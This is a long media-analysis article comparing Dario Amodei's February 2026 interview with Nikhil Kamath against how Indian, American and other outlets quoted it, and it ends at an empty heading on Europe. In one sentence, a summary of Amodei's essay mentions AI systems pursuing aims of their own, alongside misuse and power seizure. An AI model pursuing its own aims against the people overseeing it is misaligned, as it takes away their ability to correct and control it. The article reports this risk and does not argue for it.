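# How the world's media received Dario Amodei's AI "tsunami" interview with Nikhil Kamath

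## What did Amodei say, and in what setting?

In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, gave an interview in Bangalore to Nikhil Kamath, an Indian investor who hosts a podcast for would-be entrepreneurs. About twenty minutes in, Amodei complained that AI had come close to matching human intelligence and that society had barely noticed. He compared it to a tsunami that is already visible on the horizon but that people explain away as a trick of the light. The comparison takes up a few sentences of the 68-minute episode, but news outlets in India, the United States, Europe and China reported it.

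Amodei came to AI from biology. He studied physics, took a doctorate in biophysics and was heading for a professorship when, by his own account, he began to despair of people ever understanding proteins because they were so complex. Early neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, looked to him like a way around this problem. He worked at Baidu and Google, then led research at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In 2021 he left with several colleagues to found Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

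In The Singju Post's (2026) transcript, Amodei gave Kamath two convictions behind that move. The first was about what researchers call scaling laws, the idea that AI systems improve predictably as their makers add data, computing power and size. He likened this to a chemical reaction that continues as long as someone supplies all the ingredients in proportion. The second was that machines able to match the human brain would have enormous economic, geopolitical and safety consequences, so their builders had to get them right. He was not convinced that OpenAI was serious about doing so.

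Kamath left school after the tenth grade, worked in a call centre while trading shares on the side, and in 2010 founded the discount stockbroker Zerodha with his brother Nithin. He now also invests in start-ups. His interview series *People by WTF* began in June 2024 with Bill Gates, according to the episode list in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast People by WTF*, and has since featured the Indian prime minister Narendra Modi and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. Kamath has repeatedly asked what a 25-year-old should build, putting the question to Gates, LeCun and the Infosys co-founder Nandan Nilekani.

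Kamath had the same listeners in mind when he interviewed Amodei, and described them as aspiring entrepreneurs and as boys and girls of 20 or 25 wondering what to study. So a good part of the hour is career and business advice, more than people who know only the tsunami remark would guess. It includes Amodei's remarks on the future of coding and of India's IT firms. Amodei recommended work that involves people, the physical world or semiconductors, and he thought critical thinking might matter most.

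### Recording, teaser and full episode

Neither man says when they recorded the interview, but the most likely date is around the middle of February. Kamath mentions hearing Amodei speak at Davos, which puts the recording after the third week of January. Amodei says he is visiting India for the second time, after a trip in October, and that Anthropic's revenue there has doubled since then. Anthropic (2026) announced the same doubling on 16 February, the day it opened its Bengaluru office. Amodei's guess that "three, three and a half months" had passed since his last visit would point to late January, but he was estimating as he spoke.

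Amodei was speaking in India, where Anthropic was trying to grow. The country was by then the second-largest market for Claude.ai, the company's chat service, and he says in the interview that he is beginning to work with most or all of the big Indian IT companies.

Kamath usually releases a trailer of a minute or two before an episode. The teaser for this one appeared around 22 February and included the tsunami comparison. *Teaser for Nikhil Kamath's podcast has Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warning of AI tsunami*, a news story reposted by the Indian trade site TelecomLive, quotes the comparison but skips from the tsunami "coming at us" to the people explaining it away. It omits a sentence from the full episode, "It's so close we can see it on the horizon." Without that sentence, the people seem merely ignorant, whereas Amodei's point was that they can see the tsunami and talk themselves out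 of believing it by calling it a trick of the light.

The full episode followed on 24 February. Flecto's *The AI Tsunami is Here & Society Isn't Ready* (2026), a summary page for the video, lists its length as 4,115 seconds and carries Kamath's own title for it. In that title the tsunami has already arrived, though Amodei had put it on the horizon. In his notes to the episode, Kamath also wrote of an AI revolution that Amodei "compares to a tsunami society is actively ignoring". This is closer to what Amodei said, though he was talking about something narrower than an AI revolution. Kamath, before any newspaper, had named the whole conversation after a passing comparison. None of the ten chapters in his notes is about the tsunami.

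### The tsunami passage

The subject came up when Kamath asked about two of Amodei's essays, both of which he had read. Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, on the good that AI could do, in 2024, and followed it in January 2026 with a much darker companion, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kamath thought the essays looked like a "180-degree shift" from optimism to scepticism, and asked whether a particular moment had caused it.

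Amodei rejected the premise of the question. He said he had always had both sides in mind, and that the order of the essays depended on when he had time to write. Each took about a year of vague attempts and then a holiday on which he could finally write it. He said he had started thinking about the dark essay almost as soon as he finished the optimistic one. When Kamath asked again whether his perspective had changed, Amodei replied that it was about the same as before, because some things had gone better than he expected and others worse, and on average they cancelled out.

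He began with what had gone better. He was pleased with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, which he compared to scanning a brain. Researchers had found individual neurons that correspond to specific concepts, and circuits that keep track of rhymes in a poem. He was also encouraged by work on alignment, or getting models to behave as people want and expect, and by the "constitution", a document of values and principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude.

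Amodei then turned to his disappointment with society's response. He was surprised that we are "so close to these models reaching the level of human intelligence" without wider recognition of what is about to happen. He compared AI to a tsunami that people explain away by saying, "Oh, it's not actually a tsunami. That's just a trick of the light." He said governments had not acted on the risks because the public had not become aware of them, and that there was even an ideology of accelerating as fast as possible. Overall, he said, technical work on controlling AI had gone "maybe a little better" than he expected and societal awareness "maybe a little worse".

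Amodei said all this in a single answer. The Singju Post's editors inserted the heading "The Tsunami on the Horizon" partway through, which makes the passage look like a new topic, but Kamath did not ask a new question there. Amodei describes two sides that he says balance out, and the tsunami illustrates only the second. A listener who hears only that part will probably conclude that he has grown more frightened, which Kamath had suggested and Amodei had just denied.

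Some outside evidence supports the denial. When the January essay came out, Fortune (2026) noted that he had worried about catastrophic risks for years. His timeline had also hardly changed, since he has recalled that in the cheerful 2024 essay he already expected very powerful AI to arrive in 2026 or 2027. The two essays differ mainly in which consequences he chose to write about.

### Three claims, and no numbers

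The passage runs together three claims that need different evidence.

Amodei forecasts that human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, is close, and he marks this as his own opinion with the words "in my view". He does not mention superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. Later in the interview, he asks himself whether AI will be better than us at basically everything, including robotics and the human touch. He treats that as a separate, longer-term question and says it is possible, "maybe even likely".

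Amodei's claim that society does not recognise this is about public opinion, so a poll could test it, but he cites no poll and names nobody. It is also not quite clear what he thinks people are failing to see, since he starts with how capable the models are about to become and ends with how dangerous they might be. People who want to accelerate as fast as possible presumably accept the first and dispute the second. The tsunami comparison fits them badly, because they see the wave coming and want it to arrive sooner.

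Amodei overstates how little governments have done. He tells Kamath that there "certainly hasn't been action", but a few minutes earlier he had described SB 53, a California law that requires the largest AI companies to disclose the safety and security tests they have run. His complaint would hold if he meant action on the scale he thinks the risks deserve. He also says governments are idle because the public is unaware, but gives no argument for this.

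In the tsunami passage, Amodei gives no date or probability and does not mention jobs, so an outlet that attached a year or a percentage to the tsunami must have taken it from somewhere else. He also does not say what the wave will do when it lands. The image suggests destruction, and it is fair to hold him to it, but elsewhere in the same hour he compares AI to a car heading somewhere good, on a road with trees and potholes to steer around.

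### What he had said in the weeks before

*The Adolescence of Technology*, which Amodei published on 26 January, has the numbers that the tsunami passage lacks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column, which had the text in advance, gave its length as 38 pages and presented it as an attempt to jar people into a debate. Amodei pictures "powerful AI" as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He writes that it could be one to two years away or considerably further off. He sees "a decent chance" that it arrives within one to two years and "a very strong chance" that it arrives within the next few. If the present rate of improvement continues, which he says is not certain, he thinks AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years.

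These dates are for a stronger kind of AI than the one he described to Kamath. A country of geniuses is well past "the level of human intelligence". If these dates are right, human-level AI must come at least as soon, and that may be all he meant by "so close".

The jobs figure also appears in the essay, which repeats a warning Amodei first gave in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He agrees that AI is probably not displacing jobs yet, and complains that some people missed the time range and thought he was describing the present.

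The essay also spells out the risks he left vague in Bangalore. AI systems might pursue aims of their own. Terrorists might use them to build weapons, especially biological ones, and dictators or companies might use them to seize power. Even a peaceful AI might put masses of people out of work, and its indirect effects could come too fast for societies to absorb. He thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully. But he writes that "Humanity needs to wake up", that many US policymakers seem to see nothing to worry about, and that some deny the risks exist.

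The second place is a long interview with the American podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, released on 13 February, days before the conversation in Bangalore or very near it. Patel's transcript, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, opens with a question about the biggest change of the past three years. Amodei answers that the technology has advanced roughly as he expected, and that he is most surprised by "the lack of public recognition" that "the end of the exponential" is so near. By the exponential he means the steep, steady rise in models' abilities, from the level of a bright school pupil to that of a university student and then to something like that of a professional. It ends when they reach the country of geniuses. He finds it "absolutely wild" that people inside and outside the industry are still arguing over the same tired political issues. The essay has nearly the same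 phrase about tired old hot-button issues.

Amodei's answer to Kamath had the same structure as that reply. He said that AI is progressing more or less on schedule and that the public is behind. In Bangalore he added the image of the tsunami, which shifts the meaning a little. Near the end of the interview with Patel, he says that the average person on the street "has no idea", whereas people who call the tsunami a trick of the light know enough to try to explain it away. They resemble the people in the essay who decide every few months that AI is "hitting a wall", while by Amodei's account its abilities keep rising smoothly.

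Amodei also told Patel he was 90 per cent confident that the country of geniuses would exist within ten years. He attributed about half of the remaining doubt to upheavals such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed the chip factories, and the rest to tasks where it is hard to check whether a machine has done well, like writing a novel or making a fundamental scientific discovery. Later in the interview he put the ten-year figure at "99%, 95%", so it is best read as approximate. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to three years. He was definite that it had not happened yet, because if it had, he said, everyone in the room and everyone in Washington would know it.

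A reporter who knew both sources could therefore accurately write that Amodei expects AI to surpass the human level within a few years, but it would be wrong to present that timeline as part of the tsunami remark.

### "Predict the future for free"

Kamath's last question was what Amodei knew that Kamath and all of his people did not. Amodei didn't think it was very much, because most of his worldview could be derived from what is publicly visible. Over ten years, he had repeatedly encountered a temptation to stop short of a conclusion because it would be too weird or too big a change, or because nobody else seemed to believe it. Yet "just extrapolating the simple curve" had kept leading to things that almost no one expected but that then happened. He said it was almost as if "you can predict the future for free". He thought anyone should be able to do this, but that it happens surprisingly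 rarely. He added that it takes a few empirical observations and some intuition to start from, as well as logic.

The tsunami passage leaves out this reasoning. Scaling laws describe the curve, and on this view people who call the tsunami a trick of the light have seen the curve but not extrapolated it. The argument works only if the curve continues, and Amodei does not think every curve does. He told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, and guessed that this growth would slow somewhat in 2026.

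A curve of what machines can do also doesn't show what will happen to the people who do the same work. Amodei had given Kamath an example about 25 minutes earlier. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had predicted that AI would replace radiologists. Amodei said that AI did become better than radiologists at reading scans, but that there are no fewer radiologists today because they now walk patients through the scan and talk to them.

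## How did Indian news outlets report the interview?

Indian outlets first covered the interview from the teaser, around 22 February, and then from the full episode, on 24 and 25 February. The news agency IANS then sent a story, mainly about the AI "tsunami", to papers and websites across the country. Several outlets also wrote about work. Amodei had told an audience of young Indians that AI was taking over coding, and he had told Kamath, in Bangalore, that the city's IT firms could adapt.

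### From the teaser to the wire story

The teaser gave reporters little material. The story that TelecomLive reposted combines the tsunami comparison with the enormous economic and geopolitical stakes of AI and Amodei's wish that its future not rest with a few leaders, himself included. In the full episode, he mentions the economic and geopolitical implications while explaining why he left OpenAI, and raises the concentration of power separately, when Kamath asks whether he is equipped for the position he now holds. In the short clip, all three sound like parts of one warning. IANS made a similar connection two days later, when it reported that society was not fully prepared for the economic and geopolitical changes that advanced AI could bring.

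IANS released its story from New Delhi on 24 February, the day of the episode. *‘AI tsunami’ is coming, world dangerously underprepared*, in the Morung Express, a newspaper in the north-eastern state of Nagaland, copies it directly. Lokmat Times (2026) had the same text online by 18:15 Indian time. Ommcom News (2026), in Odisha, put its own name in the byline. LatestLY ran only the opening two sentences, and the Free Press Journal (2026) updated its copy the next morning. All five kept the headline almost word for word. To anyone who searched for the story that week, several newsrooms would have seemed to agree about what Amodei said, although only IANS had written the story.

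Other outlets wrote their own versions. The financial news site Moneycontrol published *'AI tsunami is coming'* (2026), and the broadcaster NDTV posted a video with a short summary, *'An AI Tsunami Is Coming, And No One’s Ready'*.

### How the wording changed

| Version | Wording | Difference from what Amodei said |
|---|---|---|
| Full episode, in The Singju Post's transcript | A tsunami "coming at us", "so close we can see it on the horizon" | None |
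| Teaser story, reposted by TelecomLive | A tsunami "coming at us", which people then explain away | The sentence about the horizon is missing |
| IANS text, in The Morung Express | An "AI tsunami" is approaching, followed by the full comparison | "AI" added, "in my view" left out |
| IANS headline, in The Morung Express | "‘AI tsunami’ is coming, world dangerously underprepared" | "Dangerously underprepared" added |
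| Headline on NDTV's video | "An AI Tsunami Is Coming, And No One’s Ready" | In quotation marks, but he does not say it |
| Moneycontrol's *'AI tsunami is coming'* | "we are ... so close to these models reaching the level of human intelligence" | "In my view" replaced by three dots |

IANS put "AI tsunami" in quotation marks, which makes the phrase look like Amodei's own words, but he never says it. It was already in the headline of the teaser story and in Kamath's title for the episode, and it is fair shorthand.

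"Dangerously underprepared" is a bigger change. The headline is stronger than the report beneath it, in which IANS wrote only that society is "not fully prepared". In the tsunami passage, Amodei complains about a lack of recognition and of government action but does not mention preparation. He would quite possibly accept the headline, given his January essay, but the nearest wording is in Kamath's title, where society "isn't ready".

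Moneycontrol gave the longest quotation of the three, and it is accurate except for an ellipsis that replaces the words marking the forecast as Amodei's opinion. IANS also dropped those words and reported, as if it were settled, that AI "is reaching human-level capabilities much faster than most people realise".

The IANS wire story included the sentence about the horizon, which was missing from the teaser, and explained the tsunami comparison correctly, so its readers were better informed on this point than people who had watched only the teaser.

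More oddly, IANS wrote that Amodei, "reflecting on AI's broader trajectory", took a balanced view, and quoted him as saying, "My instinct is we're about to cure a lot of diseases." He said that about forty minutes after the tsunami passage, in reply to a question about investments. Kamath had asked which stock he would buy with a hundred dollars. Amodei refused to name one, so Kamath asked for an industry, and he chose biotech. Amodei had also balanced the tsunami answer itself by first saying that interpretability and alignment were going well, but IANS left this out. NDTV's headline is the most alarming in the table, but its summary mentions his optimism about both fields and his view that technical work on controlling AI may be ahead of expectations.

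### Kamath's words under Amodei's name

The IANS wire story also joined Amodei's words to Kamath's with an ellipsis and attributed all of them to Amodei. Amodei was explaining that models now learn mathematics and coding largely by attempting problems, so "you're not really getting data in the traditional sense". Kamath suggested, "It's more synthetic. You're creating the data." Amodei accepted this description and offered another, trial and error in an environment.

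The error barely changes the meaning, but it is a clue to the text's source. New India Abroad's *Nikhil Kamath, Anthropic CEO on AI’s biotech impact* has nearly the same spliced quotation, though the article has a different theme. Both reports also follow the line about curing diseases with a remark on responsible development, which Amodei does not make at that point in the conversation. New India Abroad credits its photograph as a "Handout". Both outlets most likely worked from publicity material sent out with the episode, although one could have copied from the other.

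New India Abroad wrongly attributed another of Kamath's remarks to Amodei, the comparison of prompting an AI model to playing a musical instrument. Kamath had said it was like playing a piano, and that he had heard this from someone else.

NDTV made a more serious mistake of the same kind. According to NDTV's *What's Anthropic's Plan In India?*, Amodei compared AI's rise to the steam engine, "a technology that transformed productivity", and said that at the start of a change "you need a human to operate the steam engine". Kamath said that, as an objection. He worried that the operator becomes less and less relevant as the machine improves, and asked whether Indian IT firms were in the operator's position. NDTV presented his doubt as part of Amodei's case for partnership and left out Kamath's later reply that he did not fully believe the answer, so its readers could not tell that he had disagreed.

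Some other quotations match nothing that either man says. Moneycontrol's second story, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s career advice for young Indians* (2026), quotes Amodei as likening the present to "standing on the shore while a massive wave gathers in the distance". TelecomLive's *‘Coding goes away first, engineering takes longer,’ warns Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* uses a similar image without quotation marks, so a reporter's paraphrase probably became a quotation. The new version also loses the point of Amodei's comparison, in which people argue that there is no tsunami rather than just stand and watch it. The Moneycontrol story ends by saying Amodei suggested that those who position themselves wisely could ride the wave, which he does not say either.

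Moneycontrol and IANS also made Amodei's prediction about software engineering sound more imminent. He said that AI doing it "end to end is going to happen as well", and gave no date. Moneycontrol's *'AI tsunami is coming'* quoted him as saying that it "will happen soon", and IANS wrote that it could happen "sooner than many expect". Moneycontrol's career story reported his remark correctly.

Northeast Herald's *As AI takes over tech, Anthropic CEO urges youth to choose people-focused*, which uses copy from the news agency IBNS, quotes a timeline Amodei had given at Davos, where he said "we might be six to twelve months away" from models doing most or all of what software engineers do from start to finish. The article makes clear that this forecast came from Davos rather than the interview, but summarises it as a warning that such jobs could become largely obsolete within twelve months. Amodei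 had prefaced the forecast with "I don't know", and he was talking about what a model can do, not how quickly employers would act on it.

The news site NewsBytes and the technology magazine Digit added two claims to the story, one about entry-level jobs and one about AI replacing researchers. Amodei says nothing about entry-level jobs in the interview. That claim dates from May 2025, when he warned in Axios that half of all entry-level office jobs were at risk and that unemployment could reach 10–20 per cent. The closest he comes to the claim about researchers is a short remark that mathematics and science, like code, are becoming more "AI-focused". IANS had already strengthened this into a quotation saying that AI systems are increasingly handling "scientific research", which is close to saying that they are replacing researchers.

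### What he said about coding

The second Indian story came from a career question Kamath asked about which industries AI would disrupt and which still had time. When Amodei mentioned software, Kamath asked him to separate coding from engineering. Amodei replied that "coding is going away first", then corrected himself to say that AI models were taking it over first. He thought software engineering as a whole would take longer.

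Most headlines used the words Amodei had corrected. Inshorts' *Anthropic CEO shares career advice for Indian students*, a summary of a few lines on a news app, includes "coding is going away" in its headline but omits "first". Kamath had gone further in his episode notes, writing that Amodei "makes the case that coding is a dying skill". The headline that TelecomLive reposted, which has coding going first and engineering taking longer, is closer to what Amodei said, though it too omits his view that AI will eventually do the engineering.

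Amodei thought some parts of the job might remain, such as design, knowing what users want and managing teams of AI models. If AI does 95 per cent of a task, he argued, a programmer who does the other 5 per cent becomes 20 times more productive, because a job that once took twenty hours now takes one hour of human time. When AI reaches 99 per cent, he said, "it becomes harder".

Amodei called this comparative advantage, but economists use that term for a slightly different idea, that even someone who is worse at everything still has something worth specialising in. His calculation shows how much one worker can produce, but not how many workers firms will hire. A firm whose programmers become 20 times more productive needs 20 times as much work to keep them all busy, and Amodei did not say where the demand would come from. Moneycontrol reported the 5 per cent figure as one of the more striking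 insights of the conversation and did not raise the question of demand.

Coverage of Amodei's advice to a 25-year-old focused more on the fields he listed than on his reasons. Kamath had asked for a profession that would bring "a capitalistic win in the next decade" and ruled out anything with a physical interface. Amodei suggested building on AI or joining its supply chain, and gave semiconductors as an example, partly because they do involve the physical world. He added that critical thinking "may be the most important thing to success".

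Amodei used "critical thinking" to mean the "street smarts" not to believe fakes or fall for scams, which people need because AI can now generate convincing images and video. NDTV, in a separate article on his advice, correctly explained it as the ability to tell reality from misinformation. Kamath's notes called it "our last real edge", which makes a precaution against fraud sound like humanity's remaining advantage over machines.

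### Can the IT services firms survive?

India's IT services firms write, test and maintain software for other companies, many of them abroad. Kamath grew up in Bangalore while the industry was expanding there, and he pressed Amodei harder on its future than on anything in the tsunami passage. The Free Press Journal gave the fullest account of this exchange, in an article separate from its copy of the wire story, and it attributed the steam engine correctly.

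Amodei first described the firms as partners. He said they know the Indian market better than Anthropic does, so AI could enhance their work. Kamath responded with the example of the steam engine and its operator. Amodei then conceded that AI agents would automate more and more, and called this "a problem for everyone", including Anthropic. But he thought other "moats", meaning advantages that protect a business from competitors, would matter more as software became easier to write. Many of the firms are also consultancies, with many relationships and knowledge of how institutions work.

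To explain why, he used Amdahl's law, a principle from computing that speeding up one part of a process makes the remaining parts the bottleneck. Suppose half the time on a project goes into writing code and half into learning what a client needs and getting its departments to use the result. If the coding becomes instantaneous, the project still takes half as long as before, and all of that time goes into working with the client, so a firm that is good at that work has something valuable to sell.

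"I don't know if I buy that fully," Kamath said. If he was already using AI to handle some of his conversations and relationships, agents might soon handle most of them, and the firms would lose that moat as well. This is a good objection, because the argument from Amdahl's law covers only the parts of the process that AI doesn't speed up. Amodei replied that radiologists still have jobs, but conceded that this "may not be true everywhere" and that AI might advance into new areas fast. He recommended taking things one step at a time and watching what AI actually does.

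That advice is hard to reconcile with what Amodei told Kamath at the end of the same hour, that anyone can predict the future by extrapolating a simple curve. Kamath had extrapolated this way from the steam engine, and Amodei responded by asking for patience. Amodei also had a commercial reason to be reassuring, since Anthropic wanted these firms to adopt its tools.

The Free Press Journal noticed the tension but not the commercial interest. It reported Amodei's view that AI might one day be better than people at basically everything, and concluded that his reassurances to the IT sector "come with an asterisk". It presented this view as his answer to a question about the very long run, but he had asked the question himself.

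In these reports, IANS, NDTV, Moneycontrol and the Free Press Journal quoted only Amodei and Kamath. Kamath was therefore the only critic they quoted, and NDTV's article on the India plan left him out. On 25 February, he raised a different doubt in a post that Northeast Herald embedded in its story. He wrote that Amodei was "on the absolute top of this new world", but that the conversation had left him with a question about AI companies that "aren't really profitable yet" and have "cukoo valuations".

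### An industry of almost six million people

Indian readers had good reason to follow the part of the interview about work. On 24 February, the day the episode came out, the industry association Nasscom published its annual review. It put India's technology workforce at 5.95 million for the financial year ending in March 2026, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *India's Tech Sector To Expand 6% To $315 Billion in Fiscal 2026*. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, estimates in *Technology Services Reimagination Ahead* (2026) that the sector accounts for nearly 7 per cent of GDP.

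Amodei told Kamath that AI could enhance Indian IT firms, but their investors were already nervous, partly because of Anthropic's own products. A sell-off earlier in February had wiped about $44 billion off the value of Indian IT shares. Moneycontrol linked the worldwide fall in software and outsourcing stocks to new features in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office work, and reported that people were calling the fall the "Claude Crash".

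Amodei's arithmetic is a problem for the traditional business, which depends on selling labour, often by the hour. If a task that took twenty hours takes one, a firm that bills by the hour can charge for only one. NITI Aayog describes a shift from billable hours to payment for results, which would let firms keep some of the gain.

Nasscom was more optimistic than Amodei about jobs, though it was not replying to him. It expected a net gain of 135,000 jobs for the year and, according to Bizz Buzz, more after that. Its chairperson, Sindhu Gangadharan, told Business Standard that AI would change the nature of work but also create "new jobs and new career pathways". Nasscom represents employers, so its optimism is to be expected. But by its own figures, headcount was growing by only 2.3 per cent while revenue was growing by 6.1 per cent. Its president, Rajesh Nambiar, agreed that campus hiring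 had fallen.

NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025), a government forecast prepared with Nasscom and the consultancy BCG, projects that by 2031 the sector could lose 1.5 million jobs or create up to 4 million, depending on what India does now. The gap of up to 5.5 million jobs is nearly as large as the sector's present workforce.

Headcount at the five biggest firms fell by 7,389 in the year to March 2026, mainly because of layoffs at Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest of them, according to IANS's *Top IT firms’ hiring turns negative as headcount falls over 7,000*. It then rose by 16,055 between April and September, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). Gaurav Vasu, who heads the research firm UnearthInsight, did not regard this as a revival. He expected headcount at the five firms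 to grow by 3 to 4 per cent over the full year and revenue by 2 to 4 per cent, and called the relation between the two "largely still linear". If AI were already replacing programmers on a large scale at these firms, revenue should be growing clearly faster than headcount.

According to UnearthInsight, new graduates made up 60 to 65 per cent of the net additions, although TCS planned to hire only about 25,000 of them this year, compared with 40,000 or more in earlier years. Neeti Sharma of the staffing company TeamLease Digital said the losses were among people with five to twelve years' experience in manual testing, application maintenance and infrastructure support, where AI is reducing routine work. Hiring in AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity and specialised engineering was growing by about 16 per cent a year, but Sharma warned that the people losing their jobs might not have the skills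 for those roles. Kamath had asked for advice on behalf of listeners aged 20 or 25, and neither he nor Amodei addressed mid-career workers such as software testers in their thirties.

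## How did the story travel to the United States, Europe and China?

The American business magazine Fortune published its report at 12:32 p.m. New York time on 24 February, which was after 11 p.m. in India. Lokmat Times had put the IANS text online nearly five hours earlier. The IANS text opened with Amodei's tsunami metaphor, while Fortune's report, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026), opened with the power of AI companies and mentioned the tsunami only in the second half.

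### "Almost overnight, almost by accident"

Amodei made the remark about power in answer to a question, though in Fortune it looks unprompted. Early in the conversation, Kamath told him he was "probably the most relevant person in the world" and asked whether someone who had been on the way to becoming a teacher was the best equipped for that position.

Amodei began by naming others who matter: chipmakers, their equipment suppliers, rival AI developers, firms that build applications on the models, governments and civil society. He then granted that the question was fair. In The Singju Post's transcript, he says there is "a certain randomness to how a few people end up leading these companies", and that he is "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power, which has happened "almost overnight, almost by accident".

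Fortune's headline turned Amodei's "somewhat uncomfortable" into "deep discomfort". Amodei did say "at least", which leaves room for more, but nothing else in his answer is as strong as the headline. Angelo also wrote that, according to Amodei, some AI companies had accumulated so much power partly through "pure chance". Amodei was talking about who ends up in charge of the companies, not how the companies became powerful. He later described much of his work as an attempt to preserve a balance of power "against the natural grain of this technology", so he evidently thinks AI tends to concentrate power no matter who runs the companies. His account of scaling laws suggests why. If better models need ever more data and computing power, only a few companies can afford to keep building them, so chance has little to do with how few there are.

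He described two checks on this power to Kamath. One is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of people with no financial interest in the company, which "ultimately appoints the majority of the board members". Amodei called it "some check on what one single person is doing". The other is government regulation, as long as it is sensible and does not slow the technology down.

The Trust is a reasonable answer to Kamath's question about Amodei's fitness for his job, because the trustees choose most of the directors and a board can normally replace a chief executive. The Trust does much less about the concentration of power that Amodei said made him uncomfortable. If the directors replaced him, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would all be as powerful as before.

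Kamath also saw a problem with the second check, saying regulation might suit the leading companies by making it harder for newcomers to enter. "I don't agree with that at all," Amodei replied. He pointed out that SB 53, the California disclosure law, exempts every company with less than $500 million in annual revenue, so in practice it covers only Anthropic and three or four others. He said all of Anthropic's other proposals took the same approach. That is a good defence against the charge that Anthropic wants rules to keep start-ups out, but making four or five companies publish their safety tests doesn't reduce the power they already have.

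### What Fortune added and left out

Angelo's Fortune article reported Amodei's unease about his industry's power but mentioned neither the Trust nor the California law, so its readers did not learn what he proposed to do about it.

Angelo wrote about wealth instead. The article begins with the Gilded Age railroad companies that divided North America into time zones in 1883. It then cites a Financial Times estimate that AI investment added $550 billion to the fortunes of American technology billionaires in 2025, and mentions Elon Musk's trillion-dollar pay package. Amodei had not mentioned personal fortunes in his answer about power, but he had written about them in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Angelo took from that essay the danger that fortunes "well into the trillions" would buy a few people outsize political influence, and a pledge by Amodei and his six co-founders to give away 80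 per cent of their wealth.

Amodei himself connected power with wealth, though he did so in the essay and not in Bangalore. That connection changes the subject somewhat, because Kamath had asked about control of the companies, and a founder who gives away most of his money can still run the company.

Kamath did raise wealth later, and more sharply than Fortune did. He asked whether Amodei's warnings weren't "a bit like rich people saying capitalism is bad". He argued that if the rich believed that, the simplest thing would be to stop accumulating wealth and nudge their friends to do the same. Amodei answered that he does not think AI is bad, and that a closer comparison would be a rich person who considers capitalism a force for good but wants society to deal with pollution and inequality. This explains his position but doesn't address Kamath's point about giving something up. The 80 per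 cent pledge would have been a more direct reply, but he didn't mention it. Angelo included the pledge but left out Kamath's question.

Readers of Fortune had to guess what the tsunami was, because the article never mentions human-level AI. Angelo quoted Amodei's sentence about seeing the tsunami on the horizon, which the teaser lacks, but not the one before it, in which he says that models are close to "reaching the level of human intelligence". Angelo wrote that AI progress "is about to skyrocket", whereas Amodei expects the fairly steady rise he had described to Patel to continue. Angelo also described many people as "ignorant" of what AI can do, and the teaser had given the same impression.

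The article ends with Amodei's assurance that "Warning about risks is not in our commercial interest". Placed just after the tsunami comparison, the quote reads as a defence of it. In the recording, he says it several minutes before the comparison, in reply to Kamath's suggestion that AI companies might have to project humility as part of the business.

Angelo usefully added that Anthropic is itself "part of the seismic shift" that produced the wave. The company had recently released tools for sales and finance, which triggered a sell-off in software shares, and on the day of the episode it launched more for human resources and investment banking. Amodei's comparison of AI to a tsunami, a natural event, obscures the fact that companies make AI and decide when to release it. IANS had repeated the comparison without remarking on this.

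### Who copied whom?

The American technology site Futurism published a mocking report by Landymore in the same week. *Anthropic CEO Warns of “Tsunami” on Horizon* called the podcast "WTF Is", as Angelo had, although the episode appeared under the name *People by WTF*. The two American reporters could have confused the names independently, because Kamath has also run an older series called *WTF is*. Still, a shared mistake is usually better evidence of copying than a shared correct fact, which anyone can find by checking.

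The small differences between the quotations help to narrow down where each report came from.

| Report | How it identifies Kamath or his podcast | How people explain the tsunami away | Sentence about the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| TelecomLive, on the teaser | Zerodha co-founder, *People by WTF* | "these explanations for" | Missing |
| IANS text in The Morung Express | Zerodha co-founder | "explanations like" | Included |
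| The Singju Post | *People by WTF* | "explanations like" | Included |
| Angelo, in Fortune | Indian investor, "WTF Is" | "these explanations" | Included |
| Landymore, in Futurism | Indian investor, "WTF Is" | "these explanations" | Included |

The phrase "these explanations" appears in Fortune and Futurism but not in IANS. It had already appeared in the Indian story about the teaser two days earlier, so it isn't an American variant. Amodei probably said "these explanations", and somebody tidied it into "explanations like" for the text that IANS used. The Singju Post's transcript also has the tidier wording, and elsewhere it lacks small words that reporters heard. For example, Angelo quotes Amodei as saying "I would say almost overnight", and the transcript omits "I would say". None of this affects the meaning, but a quotation that differs slightly from the transcript isn't necessarily the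 reporter's mistake.

The description of Kamath is also weak evidence. Indian reporters could call him the co-founder of Zerodha and expect readers to know the company. An American writer would have needed to explain what Zerodha was, and the obvious way to avoid that was to call him an "Indian investor".

Angelo cannot have relied on the teaser story alone, because that story lacks the sentence about the horizon. The IANS text has only a tidied version of the sentence. Angelo most likely worked from the full episode, or from a transcript closer to the recording than The Singju Post's.

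Landymore's Futurism report must also have had a source other than Fortune for its quotations, the simplest candidate being the episode itself. It quotes two remarks that Fortune omits, the sentence about human intelligence and Amodei's complaint that there "certainly hasn't been action" on the risks. It also includes the words "in my view", which IANS and Moneycontrol's *'AI tsunami is coming'* had dropped. In the line about the trick of the light, Landymore kept an "oh" that Angelo dropped.

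It could still have got the idea for the story from Fortune. Both reports point out that Anthropic is helping to make the wave, and both cite the market's reaction to Claude Cowork. Angelo put the losses at a trillion dollars and Landymore at hundreds of billions, so Landymore at least didn't copy the number. But the sell-off was big news that month, and anyone writing about Anthropic might have thought of it.

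### The story in Europe

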